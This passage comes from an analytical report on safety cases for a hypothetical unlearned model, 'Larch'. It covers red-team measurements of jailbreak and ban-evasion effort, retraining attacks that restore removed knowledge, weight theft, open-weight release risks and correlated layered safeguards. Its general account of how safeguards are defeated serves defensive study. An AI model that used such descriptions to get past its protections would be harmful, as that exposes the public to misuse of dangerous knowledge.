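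The answer is also sensitive to the other estimates. If Larch's original knowledge would raise the chance of success to 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, the developer's own value of $q$ would give 0.12 added successes a year, six times the threshold. If the threshold were one in a million a year, $q$ would have to be below one in 200,000, which no red team could demonstrate.

Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical thresholds in their cyber template for this sort of reason. They thought tying test results to a number would suggest a rigour the field doesn't have. The objection is good if the developer presents 0.01 as a measurement, but the calculation is still useful for finding which doubts matter. Here, a slightly more accurate exam score would hardly change the estimate, so the developer should spend its next month on better retraining attacks.

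### How Clymer and colleagues connect effort with harm

The weakest input is $q$, which the developer more or less has to guess. Clymer and colleagues replace that kind of guess with a measurement of how long a red team takes to get past a model's protections. Their example is a hosted assistant that has dangerous knowledge, so the developer relies on refusals, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, daily repairs and rewards for reported jailbreaks. They leave out unlearning and describe current unlearning methods as fragile.

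The method works as follows:

1. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered.
2. Red-teamers try to get the answers. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of effort.
3. The developer doesn't actually ban the red-teamers, because that would interrupt the test. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
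4. The developer combines the records into an estimate of $E(r)$, the time an attacker must spend on evasion to get $r$ requests answered.
5. An "uplift model" converts that time into expected harm.

The expected harm in a year is:

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts, $D$ is the average harm from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for a novice who spends time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

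The protections enter through the time an attempt takes:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

$Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day to an unprotected assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success with that assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the chance with the protected one. With invented figures, a novice who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100. If evading the protections adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days for the same chance of success. Suppose all 50 of Larch's novices would persist for 20 days but only one in ten for 80, and those who give up gain nothing. The protections would then cut the added successes from 0.2 a year to 0.02.

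A jailbreaker may have to work for every answer, so $E(r)$ grows with the number of requests, but someone who retrains an unlearned model has to do so only once. If the retraining takes two days, an attempt goes from 20 days to 22, and few people who would spend 20 days on a biological weapon will give up over another two. The attacker can then share the restored model, so the extra time for everyone else is close to zero.

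Where nobody can retrain the model, unlearning works by lowering $p_{\text{pre}}$, because even a user who gets past every filter finds a less helpful assistant. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected assistant. For Larch, "unprotected" has to mean the model before unlearning. Otherwise the red team could get full marks for extracting a useless answer.

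Unlike the simple calculation with $q$, the method gives the developer a figure it can update as the red team gets better. But Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and most of those inputs are still expert guesses. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although more people might try if the model is helpful. The method suits attacks that take weeks and many requests. If a few answers were enough, the developer would have no time to react.

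### Larch under different kinds of access

| Access | Claims under most pressure | Protections besides unlearning | Result on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted without fine-tuning | 2 and 4 | Classifiers, account checks, repairs, withdrawal | Could succeed as a safeguard argument |
| Hosted with fine-tuning | 2, 3 and 4 | The same, with checks on training data and on each customised version | Succeeds only if the developer catches harmful retraining |
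| Open weights | All five | None that the user can't remove | Fails |
| Stolen weights | All five | None once the thief has a copy | Fails, so the developer has to prevent the theft |

If the developer hosts Larch and doesn't offer fine-tuning, the failure of Claim 3 matters less because users can't change the weights. The developer is then making a safeguard argument, so it has to show that the weights are protected. It also has to screen uploads and search results, because Claim 4 is false without that screening.

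Fine-tuning raises Claim 3 again. Screening a customer's training data is harder still if the customer disguises it, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting such disguises as an open problem. Testing each customised version avoids that difficulty, but a developer with thousands of business customers will be tempted to keep the tests short. A sensible compromise would be to let customers fine-tune Larch automatically on most subjects, and to reserve anything close to biology for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

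Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use it like an open-weight model, and so can everyone else if the thief publishes them. Clymer and colleagues' example includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. A stolen copy of Larch would lack the classifiers and account checks, which run on the developer's servers. Unlearning is the only one of Larch's protections that the copy would keep, so unlearning would be very valuable if it withstood retraining.

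A thief might also steal the copy saved before unlearning and avoid having to retrain the model. The developer needs that copy for research, including the comparison that would test Claim 4, but should guard it at least as closely as the released version or delete it once the tests are finished.

### Why open release is the hardest case

A developer can repair or withdraw a hosted model when someone finds a defeater. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

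Suppose someone completely defeats the unlearning and publishes the method. With Larch's figures, if the developer withdraws the hosted model within a month, the expected number of added successful attacks is about 0.2 ÷ 12, or 0.017. This is slightly too low, because some attackers will have saved what they needed before the withdrawal. If the weights are public, the expected number is 0.2 every year, or one over five years, which is about 60 times the figure for the hosted model.

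Such a defeat also becomes more likely over time. If there were a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody would restore the knowledge and post the result, the chance over five years would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 per cent. This is plausible, since people have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Only one skilled person has to succeed, so it no longer matters that most novices couldn't retrain Larch themselves.

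Before release, the developer would therefore have to foresee every attack that anyone will invent while copies of Larch are still worth using. Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for an open system may need more foresight for this reason. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

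Open weights help with finding defeaters, because any researcher can examine and attack the model, but the developer can't act on what they find. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so that a limited group can use it first and the developer can change its plans. Larch's developer could invite outside teams to retrain the weights on its own computers for several months, with a reward for the cheapest recovery of the removed knowledge. If somebody restored it for $50, the developer would learn this while it could still decide not to publish the weights.

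The developer could also argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that the release adds little to what is already public. If a rival open model had already raised novices' chance of success to 0.5 per cent, Larch would add almost nothing, but this would have little to do with the unlearning.

### Combining protections

A novice who wants to misuse hosted Larch faces several protections. An account check requires her to identify herself. A classifier screens her prompt and any document she uploads. The model lacks the knowledge she wants. Another classifier screens the answer, and too many suspicious requests get her banned. Weight security prevents her from avoiding these checks by running her own copy.

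*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues for combining controls on the training data, the model and the deployed system in this way, because each has its own weaknesses. Multiplying the chances of failure would assume that the controls fail independently. On that assumption, if an attacker undoes the removal 5 per cent of the time and gets past the classifiers 10 per cent of the time, both would fail in 0.5 per cent of attempts, and Larch would add 0.001 successes a year.

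Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes. If ten protections each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten will fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Nuclear engineers require independent layers so that one cause can't defeat several at once, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024).

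For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that both fail on the same input:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' separate chances of failure, $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much each layer's results vary from one input to the next, and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between their failures, which is zero when the failures are independent.

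Larch's unlearning and its classifiers are not independent. The classifiers stop users from uploading papers that contain the missing knowledge, so an attacker who beats the classifiers can defeat the unlearning too. If she then defeats the unlearning 40 per cent of the time, both protections would fail in 4 per cent of attempts, a correlation of about 0.54. The added successes would rise from 0.001 to 0.008 a year.

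Theft would defeat both at once. Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance that someone steals and publishes the weights at the start of the year, after which novices undo the removal 90 per cent of the time. The estimate becomes:

$$0.2 \times (0.97 \times 0.04 + 0.03 \times 0.9) \approx 0.013$$

This is still below the threshold of 0.02, but 13 times the figure from multiplying. Better classifiers would not reduce the part that comes from theft, which is about two fifths of the total.

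Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the problem on seven protections around two older open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the whole stack than they would have predicted from testing each layer separately. How well a layer worked also depended on the kind of attack. One classifier cut the success rate of one kind from 74 per cent to 3 per cent, but let through 19 per cent of another kind that used a thirtieth of the effort. Their stack didn't include unlearning, and newer systems may behave differently, so the results give good reason to distrust figures calculated by multiplying the rates for each layer, but can't be used to correct them.

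Even when layers are correlated, a second one helps whenever it stops something the first lets through. To measure how much it helps, the developer has to let one red team attack the complete system. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test protections separately and together, because separate tests locate weak components and combined tests can expose problems that appear only when components interact. For Larch, the combined test should let the red team upload documents, and the developer should run a separate exercise in which the team starts with stolen weights.

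### When to reopen the case

The developer should decide before release which findings would make it reconsider. Some of the limits come from the calculation. With all else unchanged, the simple estimate reaches the threshold if $q$ rises to 10 per cent or the number of attempts rises to 100 a year. The developer should act well before either point, because the estimates are rough.

| Monitoring result | What it puts in doubt | First response |
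|---|---|---|
| Biologists find a route to an attack that doesn't need the removed knowledge | Claim 1 | Test Larch on that route and restrict the subject meanwhile |
| An outsider gets correct answers to questions that the developer kept private | Claim 2 | Reproduce the prompt and try variations of it |
| Someone restores the knowledge for less than the stated budget | Claim 3 | Suspend fine-tuning and recalculate |
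| Larch completes a test task with the help of search or a newly published paper | Claim 4 | Block the source or switch off search for the subject |
| The weights in use differ from the tested ones, or the classifiers checked fewer conversations than took place | Claim 5 | Restore the tested version and examine the unchecked conversations |
| Someone copies the weights or opens the original model without permission | Weight security | Assume that attackers have the model and warn the authorities |
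| Banned users return faster than the tests predicted | Account checks | Tighten the checks and recalculate |
| Police or intelligence agencies report more attempts | The estimate of 50 a year | Recalculate with the new number |

Some of these results will appear only if the developer looks for them. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and to search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as an attacker would. They suggest the developer correct any dangerous change within a month. In one of their simulations, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month is fast enough. That margin depends on the simulation's inputs, and Larch's developer would have to calculate its own margin.

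Besides an emergency plan, Goemans and colleagues want the developer to have a written procedure for revising the case. They also record a defeater that better monitoring won't remove, which is that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Larch's developer could partly answer this by writing the limits into the safety case and giving someone whose pay doesn't depend on the model's sales the power to suspend it.
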